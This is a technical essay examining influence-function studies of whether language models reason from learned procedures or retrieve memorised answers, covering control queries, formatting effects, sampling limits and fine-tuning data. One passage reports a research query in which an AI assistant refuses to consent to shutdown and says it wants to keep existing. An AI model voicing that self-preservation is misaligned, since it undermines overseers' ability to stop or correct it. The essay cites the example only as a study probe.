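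Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that methods that trace a single output to training data tend to favor examples that resemble the output in wording or syntax, even when the researcher is interested in something more abstract. Two questions with similar wording would then share influential documents whether or not the model used the same procedure to answer both.

### Questions with the answer in the prompt

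Ruis and colleagues tested this with control queries that have the answer in the prompt. One is "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", followed by an instruction to think step by step. They wrote it to match a real question about the line through (79, 47) and (80, 25), whose slope is also −22. If the prompt's topic and wording were enough to produce the correlations, the control query should also correlate with the slope questions. Its average correlation with them is only 0.05, compared with 0.32 among the smaller model's slope questions.

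This is good evidence that words such as "slope" and "line" don't explain the correlations, but weaker evidence that layout doesn't. The smaller model answered the real question with a numbered list that identifies the two points and then calculates the differences between their coordinates. It answered the control query in four short sentences, with no list or equation. The two completions differ in both calculation and layout, so we can't tell from the low correlation which of these matters.

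The control also contains some procedural knowledge. In its answer, the model wrote that finding the slope requires dividing the change in y by the change in x, although it didn't need to. If slope questions correlated because the same pages make the model more likely to state this rule, the control should have correlated noticeably with them. It did not, so the real slope questions must mostly share something else, either applying the rule to two points or setting out the work in a certain way.

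Other control queries show that format can produce sizable correlations without any calculation. In one, the model is told that there are 21 kids in the bus and asked how many there are. In another, it is told that there are 132 marbles in a jar and asked the same thing. The model only has to repeat the number, but the correlation between the two queries is 0.38, higher than the average for the same model's slope questions.

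### How many pairs stand out

To allow for such effects, Ruis and colleagues set a threshold for each task, equal to the highest correlation between any question in the task and any query outside it. They then counted how many pairs within the task exceed that threshold. For the larger model's slope questions, the threshold is 0.30. A task with 20 questions has 190 pairs, and the 40 factual questions have 780.

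| Questions | Pairs above the threshold | Share | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% | 0.95 |
| Facts, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% | 0.63 |
| Facts, 35B | 0 of 780 | 0% | |

Mathematical writing in general is unlikely to explain the slope result. The larger model also wrote out its solutions to linear equations in steps, with equations on separate lines, yet no linear-equation question correlated with a slope question above 0.30. If format explains the slope correlations, it must be a format specific to slope solutions.

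Linear equations are different. Ruis and colleagues concede that "more superficial things than procedural knowledge" can mainly explain the correlations for these questions, and they connect this with the model's weaker grasp of the task. The correlations average 0.16, compared with 0.10 among the larger model's reasoning controls, which require no working out.

Correlations also vary within each task. All 190 pairs of linear equations call for the same method, but one pair correlates at 0.95 and most don't exceed the threshold. The shared method can't explain this variation. The model may have solved some equations differently, or it may only have written the solutions differently.

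### Changing the layout but not the task

Ruis and colleagues published correlations for several pairs of queries. They chose the pairs as illustrations, so the values aren't averages, but together the pairs come close to an experiment that varies method and layout separately.

| Two queries | Same method? | Same layout? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes through (94, 62), (95, 19) and through (90, 20), (94, 64) | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
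| Slopes through (62, 31), (61, 53) and through (79, 47), (80, 25) | Yes | Fewer line breaks in one | 0.55 |
| (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15 | Yes | Yes | 0.94 |
| (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6 | Yes | Partly | 0.49 |
| The symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva | No, two unrelated facts | Yes | 0.63 |
| 21 kids in a bus and 132 marbles in a jar | Nothing to work out | Yes | 0.38 |
| A line with slope 6 and two bananas on a tree | Nothing to work out | No | 0.35 |

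The two slope pairs are the most useful comparison. In the pair with a correlation of 0.89, the solutions are identical except for the numbers. In the pair with a correlation of 0.55, the solutions use the same formula and the same sentences, and both reach −22 / 1 and give −22 as the answer. The researchers attribute the lower correlation to layout, because one solution has fewer line breaks. This is a large effect for a difference that has no bearing on the mathematics. The share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 79% to 30%.

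Line breaks may not be the whole explanation. In the pair at 0.55, one solution subtracts the second point's coordinates from the first's, and the other does the reverse. Both orders are correct, but they apply the formula slightly differently, and both solutions in the pair at 0.89 use the same order. It's also unclear which model wrote the solutions in the pair at 0.55. Ruis and colleagues attribute them to the smaller model, but elsewhere they print a different solution by that model to the question about (79, 47) and (80, 25).

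Shared layout alone can also produce a high correlation. The smaller model answered that the symbol for gold is "Au" and that a housefly larva is called a "maggot". Recalling one of these facts doesn't help with recalling the other, yet their correlation is 0.63, higher than that of the two slope questions with the same answer. They share a short "what" question and a one-sentence reply that ends with the answer in quotation marks. Such cases are rare among factual questions, however, and even very similar wording can produce no correlation. A question about the Crab Nebula and a control query about an invented "Goat Nebula" correlate at −0.03.

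Ruis and colleagues argue that superficial formatting can't be the full explanation, because the completions about the slope of 6 and the bananas look very different. They are right, but the two questions don't share a method either, so the example points to some cause other than formatting or procedure. The correlation is stronger among documents that lower the probability of the completions (0.44) than among those that raise it (about 0.2), and the researchers suggest that some documents may be generally harmful to completions of this kind.

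In the main text, the researchers write that the reasoning procedure seems to drive most of the correlation and formatting some of it. In their plain-language account, they describe "a combination of formatting and underlying procedure", which fits the examples better. Correlations are around 0.9 when both the procedure and the formatting match, and around 0.5 when the procedure matches but the formatting only partly does. Nobody has measured how far the correlation would fall if the procedure matched but the formatting were completely different.

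The labels that Command R+ gave to the top 500 documents also indicate that format matters. For the smaller model's slope questions, it applied the label for similar formatting 4,675 times. It applied the labels for calculating the slope between two points less often, 2,490 times for mathematics and 1,633 times for code. A document can have more than one label, so many of the similarly formatted documents may also teach the method.

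### High influence where nothing needs recalling

Ruis and colleagues take the lower and steadier influence on reasoning as a sign that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents than factual recall does. The control queries fit this explanation badly. Their influence totals, like those for factual questions, are higher on average and much more variable than those for reasoning, yet a model doesn't need to retrieve anything from its parameters to answer them. One control query gives the name (Wirtu) and height (29,029 feet) of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog, then asks for both. The researchers made up the mountain, so no pretraining document could have supplied the answer. Influence per nat therefore doesn't reliably distinguish retrieval from reasoning.

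The length of the completions could explain part of the difference, since most of the published factual answers are one or two sentences long, while the slope solutions run to many lines. Dividing by nats makes long and short completions comparable only if influence grows in proportion to information content, and it may grow more slowly. The gradient of a completion is the sum of the gradients of its tokens. If these point in unrelated directions, the size of the sum grows with the square root of their number. A solution with four times as many tokens and nats would then have a gradient only twice as large, so a typical document's score would double and its influence per nat would halve.

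The variation, too, may simply reflect how similar the questions in each set are. The factual questions cover mountains, insects, painters and libraries, and the controls are similarly mixed. The reasoning questions consist of two groups of twenty, and the prompts within each group are nearly identical. Such uniform questions would probably have similar totals even if the model were retrieving every step.

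This anomaly doesn't refute the view that reasoning draws on a broad set of documents. The contrast with the controls helps rule out mathematical vocabulary and the instruction to think step by step as causes of the low influence. But without a comparison between completions of similar length and style, the amount of influence can't count as independent evidence that models reason from procedures.

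### Influence that is more concentrated than expected

For the larger model, the top documents account for a slightly larger share of the influence on reasoning than on facts. Ruis and colleagues plotted influence against rank for the top 500 documents on logarithmic axes and found roughly straight lines, which means that influence falls as a power of rank. For questions the larger model answered correctly, the average exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts.

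The difference is statistically significant but small. With an exponent of −0.36, the document ranked 100th has about 19% of the influence of the top document, and with −0.32 it has about 23%. The smaller model's exponents were −0.36 and −0.34 for correct answers, and the difference disappeared when the researchers included its incorrect answers.

One of their explanations is noise. A few irrelevant documents with inflated scores would make influence look concentrated. The steepest line, with an exponent of −0.45, is for the slope question whose top-ranked document was a page about a lunar eclipse.

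Their other explanation is that a model has to see a fact many times before it remembers it, so useful documents keep appearing far down the ranking. They add that news and other web pages, which make up most of the pretraining data, are more likely to help with facts than with mathematics. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument from the amount of influence. If recalling a fact depends on many scattered documents, then relying on many documents no longer distinguishes reasoning from retrieval.

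### Code behind questions that need no calculation

Code and StackExchange are overrepresented for the reasoning questions, and Ruis and colleagues found that they are also overrepresented for the reasoning controls. A program that does arithmetic doesn't help a model that only has to repeat the number of marbles in a jar. Documents from these sources may matter because they contain questions followed by explanations, or because they train a model in a precise, technical style.

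In their plain-language account, Ruis and colleagues call the source patterns for the control and main queries "very similar" and try to explain the exceptions. Wikipedia is much less overrepresented for the factual controls, which makes sense because it has no articles about invented mountains. A source that combines scientific papers from arXiv with Markdown text is much less overrepresented for the reasoning controls. The researchers suggest that this source may matter for reasoning itself. But the worked solutions contain equations and most of the control answers don't, so the difference could come from notation.

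### Which findings survive

The control queries and the examples affect the study's five findings very differently.

The finding that questions of the same kind correlate holds for slopes, but in a weaker form. Most slope pairs have higher correlations than any produced by topic or a general mathematical style, though some unknown part of their correlation comes from layout. The evidence is weaker for two-step arithmetic, where fewer than half of the pairs are above the threshold. In the arithmetic pair at 0.94, both calculations also reach 2 before the multiplication, so the questions share a number as well as a method. The finding doesn't hold for linear equations.

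The influence scores are still lower and steadier for reasoning, and code is still overrepresented, but these patterns no longer support one explanation over the other.

Of these patterns, the rarity of answers near the top of the reasoning rankings is the hardest to explain by format. A bias towards similar formats could push a times table down the ranking, because it looks nothing like a worked solution. But such a bias didn't hide the answers to factual questions. The pest-control page about maggots and the Portuguese news report about Everest were still among the influential documents, although neither resembles the model's answer in form.

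The finding that documents with the slope formula rank high also holds up, for a similar reason. The JavaScript program has no sentences about substituting values and no worked example, so its layout can't explain its influence on a solution written in English. But it shares the word "slope" and the pattern of the formula with the solutions. A simple check would be whether the program also ranks high for the control query about a slope of −22, which mentions the rule but never applies it.

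### A control that would separate method from layout

A better set of control queries would match the completions as well as the prompts. Researchers could ask for the midpoint of two points and set out the answer exactly like a slope solution, with the formula, then the substitution, then the result. They could also write slope solutions in ordinary prose, without line breaks or stock phrases. If the scores reflect the method, the prose solutions should correlate strongly with the standard slope solutions, and the midpoint solutions should not. If the scores reflect layout, the reverse should hold. Because the calculation works for any text, the researchers could write all the completions themselves and keep them the same length, but they would need to check that the model assigns each version a reasonably high probability.

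The documents need a similar control. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) builds one to test methods for finding the source documents for answers to factual questions. It uses "anti-documents", which keep the topic, style and much of the wording of an article but omit or alter the facts that answer the question. Unlike a method that detects support for the answer, one that only detects resemblance should rank these highly. The idea would carry over to procedures.

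For slopes, an anti-document could be a textbook page with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus. Its counterpart would teach the correct formula in an unfamiliar form, such as a dialogue or a program with unhelpful variable names. Influence functions estimate the effect of adding a document, so researchers can score pages that were never in the training data. They would have to correct for gradient size, because the model assigns a lower probability to a false formula than to a true one, which makes the false formula's gradient larger.

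They could also score each page against two completions that differ only in whether the model subtracts or adds the coordinates, and take the difference between the two scores. Sindlinger and colleagues used this contrast for grammar, and it would cancel most of the influence that comes from layout. None of these tests requires retraining, so other groups could run them on an open model such as Ai2's Olmo.

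## What the searched data could have missed

The Command R findings cover only the 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues scored, a small part of the text Cohere used to train the models. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite conclusion therefore remains possible. When the models reason, they might rely on documents so rare that none were in the sample. The top of each ranking would then contain only the highest-scoring of many unimportant documents, and a search of the full corpus might rank documents containing the answers first. The study also did not examine anything the models learned after pretraining.

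### How likely a sample is to contain a rare document

Suppose the sample contains a fraction f of the corpus, and n documents in the corpus contain a particular answer. Each of these documents stays out of the sample with probability 1 − f, so all n stay out with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

The sample has 2.5 billion tokens, so f, the fraction of the corpus sampled, would be 0.1% if the corpus had 2.5 trillion. That corpus size is hypothetical, but it shows how quickly the chances change. The last two columns of the table are for a model that retrieves the result of each step, and they assume that each step appears in a separate set of n documents.

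| Documents with the answer (n) | One answer in the sample | Both steps of a sum | All three steps of a slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Bad luck with obscure facts is probably one reason why the search so often failed to find answers to the larger model's factual questions.

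The objection is weak for simple arithmetic, because results such as 7 − 4 = 3 must appear in so many documents that a random sample of 5 million would almost certainly include some of them.

Slope questions use numbers from 0 to 100, so there are 10,201 possible subtractions instead of 441, and probably few pages contain any particular one, such as 19 − 62 = −43. If 100 documents in the corpus contain it, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 10%. The absence of such answers from the top of the slope rankings is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't retrieve them.

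The search could miss an answer that is too rare to appear in the sample, but it could also miss a common one, because the effect of one more copy may be too small to stand out in the scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives some support for this concern. It reports that redundancy makes attribution less accurate, using a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the corpus at a time.

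### Reasons to doubt the rare-document explanation

Ruis and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely for three reasons. One is that the top-ranked documents are clearly relevant, while answers to many steps are in the sample but rank low. The relevance of the top documents is weak evidence, since documents outside the sample could be more relevant still. The low-ranking answers are better evidence, because a model that relied on retrieval could have used them, but nearly all of them are answers to arithmetic steps.

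The researchers also argue that the correlations between queries of the same kind are highly significant, with p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸. But with 5 million documents, even a correlation of about 0.0025 would reach that level. The size of the correlations is more informative, and for slope queries it shows that many ordinary documents affect different queries in similar ways. The correlations would look the same, though, whether or not a few far more influential documents existed outside the sample.

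The researchers' remaining reason is that the control queries mostly don't show these correlations. But the researchers scored the same sample of documents for those queries, so this has no bearing on rare documents that may be missing from the sample.

For two-step arithmetic, their further point that such simple sums are unlikely to depend on rare text is more convincing than these three arguments.

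The number of queries also makes the rare-document explanation less likely, because the sample would have to lack the decisive documents for all 60 reasoning queries. If each query depended on 50 documents of its own and f were 0.1%, the chance of missing all 3,000 would be about 5%. With 10 documents per query, it would be 55%. So the explanation is plausible only if the decisive documents are extremely rare. In a corpus of 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 5 billion documents of 512 tokens each, 50 documents would be one in every 100 million.

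This calculation assumes that the queries don't share their decisive documents. If the models learned to subtract from a few exceptional textbook pages, the sample would probably miss all of those pages, and they would be missing for every query. But the models would then be learning a procedure from rare documents rather than retrieving answers.

### A wider search for the answers

Ruis and colleagues also searched a random subset of the documents outside the top 500 to find out whether the answers were in the sample at all. They then counted how many of the documents with answers ranked in the top 0.02%, or about 1,000 documents. A document counted if it contained the full answer to a factual query or the answer to at least one step of a reasoning query.

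| | Documents found | In the top 0.02% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning steps | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| 7B, facts | 73 | 35 | 48% |
| 35B, reasoning steps | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 35B, facts | 17 | 15 | 88% |

Four of the smaller model's nine high-ranking documents make up the two complete answers that the main search had already found. The other five each contain a single step and don't combine into a complete answer. The researchers found one more complete answer for this model, split between documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. The second is among the roughly 2,650 documents estimated to lower the completion's probability most, so its low rank doesn't mean it is irrelevant.

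The 21% figure overstates the chance that a page with the answer to a step ranks high. The researchers had Command R+ check every document in the top 500 but searched only part of the rest, so they were much more likely to find an answer if it ranked high. If they searched a tenth of the rest, the 34 lower-ranked documents found for the smaller model would represent about 340, and the share in the top 0.02% would fall from 21% to about 3%. The same correction would lower the share for facts from 48% to about 8%. The comparison between facts and steps is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

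Even 3% is far above chance, since a randomly placed document would reach the top 0.02% only once in 5,000 times. Pages with the answers to steps tend to rank high, as step recall predicts. But these pages are often full of arithmetic, and they may rank high because they teach it rather than because they contain the answers. That is probably why the worksheet on the order of operations ranks high for 11 different arithmetic queries. A fairer test would compare pages that contain the required step with similar pages that contain other sums.

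The cutoff also makes some answers look less influential than they are. The document containing 4 + 5 = 9 ranks 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2, so it misses the cutoff despite ranking above 99.96% of the sample. In it, someone trying to arrange whole numbers into small equations lists dozens of them, such as 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 + 7 = 8. We can't tell from the rank whether such a page could help a model learn how to add or could supply the answer.

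For the larger model, the claim that answers were present but unimportant has very little support. The researchers found only seven documents with answers to steps, four of which ranked high, and that is too few for a useful comparison with facts. If answers to steps and facts were equally likely to rank high, a gap at least this large in favor of facts would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that a model had answers available but didn't rely on them comes almost entirely from the smaller model's arithmetic.

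### What the models learned after pretraining

Ruis and colleagues left out the fine-tuning data because they see fine-tuning mainly as a way to make models follow instructions. They cite earlier work in which it mostly strengthened abilities that models already had, and they suggest repeating the study on the fine-tuning data. The omission could matter because the fine-tuned models wrote the completions. If the fine-tuning data included worked slope problems, some of them might have more influence than any page in the sample, and they might also explain why so many of the solutions share a layout.

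Even tracing a fine-tuned model's answer to pretraining text requires some allowance for the second stage, which Ruis and colleagues simplified by treating its curvature as the identity. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, derive a formula that keeps the curvature of both stages. Apart from a constant factor, it is

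$$I_f(z) \propto -\,\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top \big(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}} I\big)^{-1}\big(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}} I\big)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

Here "pt" stands for pretraining and "ft" for fine-tuning. The new factor, the inverse of the fine-tuning curvature, determines how much of the document's effect on the parameters remains after fine-tuning. Replacing the fine-tuning curvature with the identity gives the scores that Ruis and colleagues used.

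The derivation assumes that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. Bao and colleagues checked this on two pairs of open models and found that the parameters moved by at most 8% of their original size. They then asked a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters questions such as where a person was born, and used the method to rank sentences that might contain the answer. With light damping, the two-stage formula found the right sentences more often than a one-stage formula or a search for shared words. With heavier damping, its advantage over the one-stage formula was small. They describe even their best results as far from perfect.

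This test by Bao and colleagues doesn't show how much accuracy Ruis and colleagues lost through their shortcut. Its one-stage formula used only the fine-tuned model, whereas Ruis and colleagues took the documents' gradients and the pretraining curvature from the base model. The test also measured recall of facts, not reasoning.

### Influence within the fine-tuning data

For a model that learns from long worked solutions, the fine-tuning examples may be the most important data to search. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies influence functions to these examples, using EK-FAC and only the multilayer perceptron parameters, as in the Command R study. It estimates how each example affects the average log-probability of 100 correct solutions, rather than tracing one completion at a time.

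Besides the LLaMA3-8B experiment, the paper describes one on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 17,000 problems with long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hard problems in both mathematics and programming had the most influence on mathematical reasoning. Among the code examples, easy ones were the most useful for programming.

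The researchers then tested these findings by retraining. They replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, keeping the dataset the same size, and also tried the reverse. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from a mathematics benchmark, and LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

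| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original mix | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder mathematics and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier mathematics and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original mix | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder mathematics and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
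| 14B, easier mathematics and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The paper emphasizes that the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the model went from three correct answers to six. The reversed mix also improved the smaller model's AIME results, which the influence scores did not predict. The results on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench mostly fit the predictions, but the differences are small. Still, the problems in these benchmarks are much harder than two-step sums and slopes, and the study suggests that influence scores can identify useful kinds of training data for them.

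The researchers also divided each example's influence among its tokens. In mathematical solutions, many of the most influential tokens were connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". Passages containing a search for a second approach after the right answer were also helpful. When the researchers removed these passages and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 77.2% to 73.8%.

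This suggests that the fine-tuning examples taught the model more about how to organize a solution than about particular results. But the token scores exaggerate the contrast. A capable model can predict the 21 after "3 × 7 =" with near certainty, so that token can have little influence, while the choice between "Therefore" and "Wait" is much less predictable. The study also grouped examples by subject and difficulty, not by whether they contained the answer to a test problem, so it doesn't test answer retrieval directly.

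*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on influence scores. It fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 20,000 long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game that requires trial and error. Both models improved on a range of reasoning tasks, and they did better on mathematics than after fine-tuning on mathematical problems whose solutions didn't show the reasoning. The results of particular Countdown sums are unlikely to be much use elsewhere, so the models must have learned something more general, such as how to try an approach and check it. According to the paper, this kind of transfer may require a base model that already has strong knowledge. The Command R study found no transfer between tasks, but it looked only at pretraining data.

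### When a model writes its own training data

During reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely, the model writes much of its own training text. If an influential example from this stage contained 3 × 7 = 21, the model might have written it, and researchers would still need to find out how it got 21 that time.

Work on influence in reinforcement learning is recent. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) called it an open question how to use influence functions to choose data for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each attempt a language model generates and uses the scores to filter out attempts with spurious reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss.

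In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) work out how one attempt can affect a model over several rounds of training. The attempt changes the parameters, so the model generates different attempts in later rounds, and these change the parameters again. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, some attempts seemed harmful when judged on a single round but proved helpful over many rounds.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing groups of attempts in two simulated robot tasks and retraining over two rounds. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one task and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the simpler TracIn method. Including the effect on later attempts made almost no difference, although two rounds leave little time for it to build up. The researchers also used their method to reduce toxic language in a language model,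 but they didn't study mathematics.

All three papers deal with data from reinforcement learning. None traces a solution back through that stage to the pretraining text, which would be necessary to repeat the Command R comparison on a current reasoning model.

### Searching everything

Sampling can be avoided if the corpus is small enough. Chang et al. scored all 365 million examples in their pretraining corpus, which cont

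ained 160 billion tokens, 64 times as much text as the Command R sample. They could do this for models with up to 8 billion parameters because they compressed the gradients and trained the models themselves. They applied the method to facts, but a similar search for sums would remove the sampling objection if the model could do arithmetic reliably.

Ai2's OLMo models make it possible to search the later training stages as well. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists public datasets for every stage of the OLMo 2 models, including the math problems used for reinforcement learning. It uses them to study how models express confidence, not how they solve problems. The later stages can matter, because *OLMoTrace* matched arithmetic in a competition solution to post-training data, a match that a search limited to pretraining text could have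 missed.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) wrote the arithmetic in the training data themselves. They trained a model with 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic, which included worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, instructions in words, and short pieces of code. The training problems could involve multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The 200 test problems all required adding first, as in "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3", so the model could not have memorized complete solutions to them. It still learned to solve all 200, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none.

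The researchers resumed training from a point when the model solved only 17 test problems, with one form of arithmetic removed from the data. For comparison, they removed the same amount of randomly chosen text instead. Each result is an average over three runs.

| Removed from training | Test problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random text | 148 |
| Instructions in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
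| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Without worked examples, the model lost the little ability it had, even though the single facts remained. Those facts should have been enough if the model only needed to store the results of steps. The smaller drop after removing single facts suggests that stored results also helped.

But the worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have failed partly because it no longer knew how to write its answers. The code and the verbal instructions showed the same method in other formats, and removing either one had little effect. So this experiment doesn't fully separate procedure from format either.

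Lee and colleagues also tested influence scores from MAGIC, which follows a document's effect through the steps of training. The predicted effects of removing text correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual effects over a full training run of a smaller model. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in the 152-million-parameter model. Rankings of individual pieces of text were hardly preserved in runs with a different random seed, but the patterns for the four forms were. Worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces, much like code in the Command R rankings.

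If Command R behaves similarly, its rankings are more reliable for kinds of documents, such as pages with the slope formula, than for individual pages. After another training run on the same data, the page with 4 + 5 = 9 might have ranked well inside the top 500 or far outside it.

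## Does influence become more abstract as models grow?

Grosse and colleagues compared models of four sizes and concluded that larger models "consistently generalize at a more abstract level than smaller models". If they are right, we could infer little about a large model from evidence that a small one retrieves its answers.

### One set of answers for four models

The four models had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic built them for research, separately from the models behind its Claude products. Grosse and colleagues described even the largest as far smaller than the leading models of 2023.

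The queries included simple facts, famous quotations, translations, role-play, short programs and word problems from GSM8K. Many of the completions came from a conversational assistant running on a model larger than any of the four. The researchers used the same completions for every model, so differences between the rankings could not come from differences in what the models wrote.

The researchers estimated that, for most queries, scanning 5 million random sequences would find ten documents as influential as the top ten from a search for shared words. They usually scanned at least 10 million.

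The researchers also filtered out documents that looked spurious because nearly all of their influence fell on one or two tokens. To find them, they split each document's influence score among its tokens, then divided the square root of the summed squares of the token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the influence is on one token, 0.71 if it is split equally between two, and 0.58 if it is split equally among three. They removed documents with a ratio above two thirds, though they don't know whether these documents' scores are errors or reflect a real effect.

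They judged abstraction by reading the most influential documents and deciding whether each was related to the query by its theme or only by its words. They had no numerical measure of it.

### From shared words to a shared theme

In the shutdown query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

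For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 documents share short strings of words with the query but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One describes how Anglican churches in colonial America became used to existing without a bishop nearby. Another is a news report about an Israeli coalition that has lost its majority and has "no right to continue existing". A page of spam comments about cannabis oil contains the phrase "as long as", which the assistant also uses.

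For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top document is a scene from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks the crew why they are leaving. The next is a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. Neither shares much wording with the query, but both are about a character who faces an ending.

The large model's full top ten is more mixed. Six of the documents involve a talking machine, a threat of extermination or a person close to death. The other four are a conversation between geometric shapes, a dispute over an unpaid truck, a political commentary and an argument about consent to medical procedures. Some of the ten also share phrases with the query. The political commentary mentions "dependence on the continuation of" certain conflicts, which resembles the assistant's statement that its existence depends on the continuation of the experiment.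 A story about aliens contains the words "continue existing". Shared wording evidently still matters in the large model, although it no longer explains most of the list.

### A word problem and a search algorithm

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The completion gives 48 + 24 = 72.

For the smallest model, the researchers skipped five documents that mostly repeat tokens such as "add". The next document is a legal text about whether the clips on an elevator cable count as safety devices. It shares the word "clips" with the problem but contains no mathematics.

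For the largest model, the top document is a transcript of someone solving school mathematics problems aloud, including one that involves dividing 300 by the tangent of 52 degrees. The second explains the friendship paradox, that people's friends have more friends than they do on average, with an example that involves adding up the friends of four girls and dividing by four. Both documents show calculations with other numbers, and Grosse and colleagues' printed excerpts don't contain the answer to Natalia's problem. This resembles the Command R result, but it rests on two documents for one question, without a systematic search for answers. The second document also repeats the word "friends", as the problem does, so its influence may not come from the arithmetic.

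The programming query removes some of these verbal clues. It gives the start of a binary search function, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The researchers replaced the informative variable names with letters such as A, B and C. The smallest model's top document repeats those letters. One of the largest model's top documents is a binary search in another programming language, Java, with ordinary names such as "left", "right" and "mid".

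The Java program is the study's best single example of a model learning a procedure independently of its surface form. But it ranked third after filtering, and Grosse and colleagues chose to show it because it was interesting. The two documents ranked above it were a Python evaluation script, whose influence came largely from its if-else statements, and a Java program for sorting. The three scores were 0.018, 0.016 and 0.015, so a document with the same algorithm had no more influence than documents with similar syntax.

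A test with translated queries depends less on a reader's judgment. For the shutdown query and a simple one about the composition of water, the researchers took the ten most influential English documents for each model and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the queries. These documents had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence rose steadily with model size. Since the translations share hardly any words with the documents, this is good evidence that larger models connect texts by meaning. However, the test covers only two queries, and larger models may simply know more Korean and Turkish.

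### What outside readers found

Grosse and colleagues also had crowdworkers describe the top six documents for seven queries and explain how each related to the query. The workers read lists for three of the four models. The researchers gave them no information about model size, which makes their descriptions a useful check on the researchers' own reading. Counting the documents that fit each query, according to those descriptions, gives an uneven picture:

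| Query | Documents counted, out of six | 810M | 6.4B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for an hourly babysitting job | Contain a calculation or mathematical problem | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| How inflation is measured | Mention the consumer price index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| A bullet fired without gravity or air resistance | At least partly about physics | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Frodo's journey to Mount Doom | About *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
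| The first US president | Name Washington as the first president | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The largest model clearly does better than the smallest on the first two queries and about equally well on the other three. The 6.4-billion-parameter model has the fewest relevant documents for every query except the mathematical one. For the inflation query, one of its top documents is a set of technical reports on the inflation of lava flows.

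These counts are rough, because six documents is a small sample and the lists include some that the filter would have removed. The instructions also warned the workers that some connections might be subtle, which encouraged them to find connections. One worker, given JavaScript code, suggested that its dollar signs might be related to the dollars in the babysitting problem. Even so, if abstraction increased steadily with model size, the increase should be easier to see in these counts.

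For the mathematical query, the change is large and happens between the two smaller models. The smallest model's top six documents are an article about German politics and five pieces of unrelated code. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list includes a discussion of percentages in recipes and a calculation of what students pay per hour of teaching.

### Size or ability

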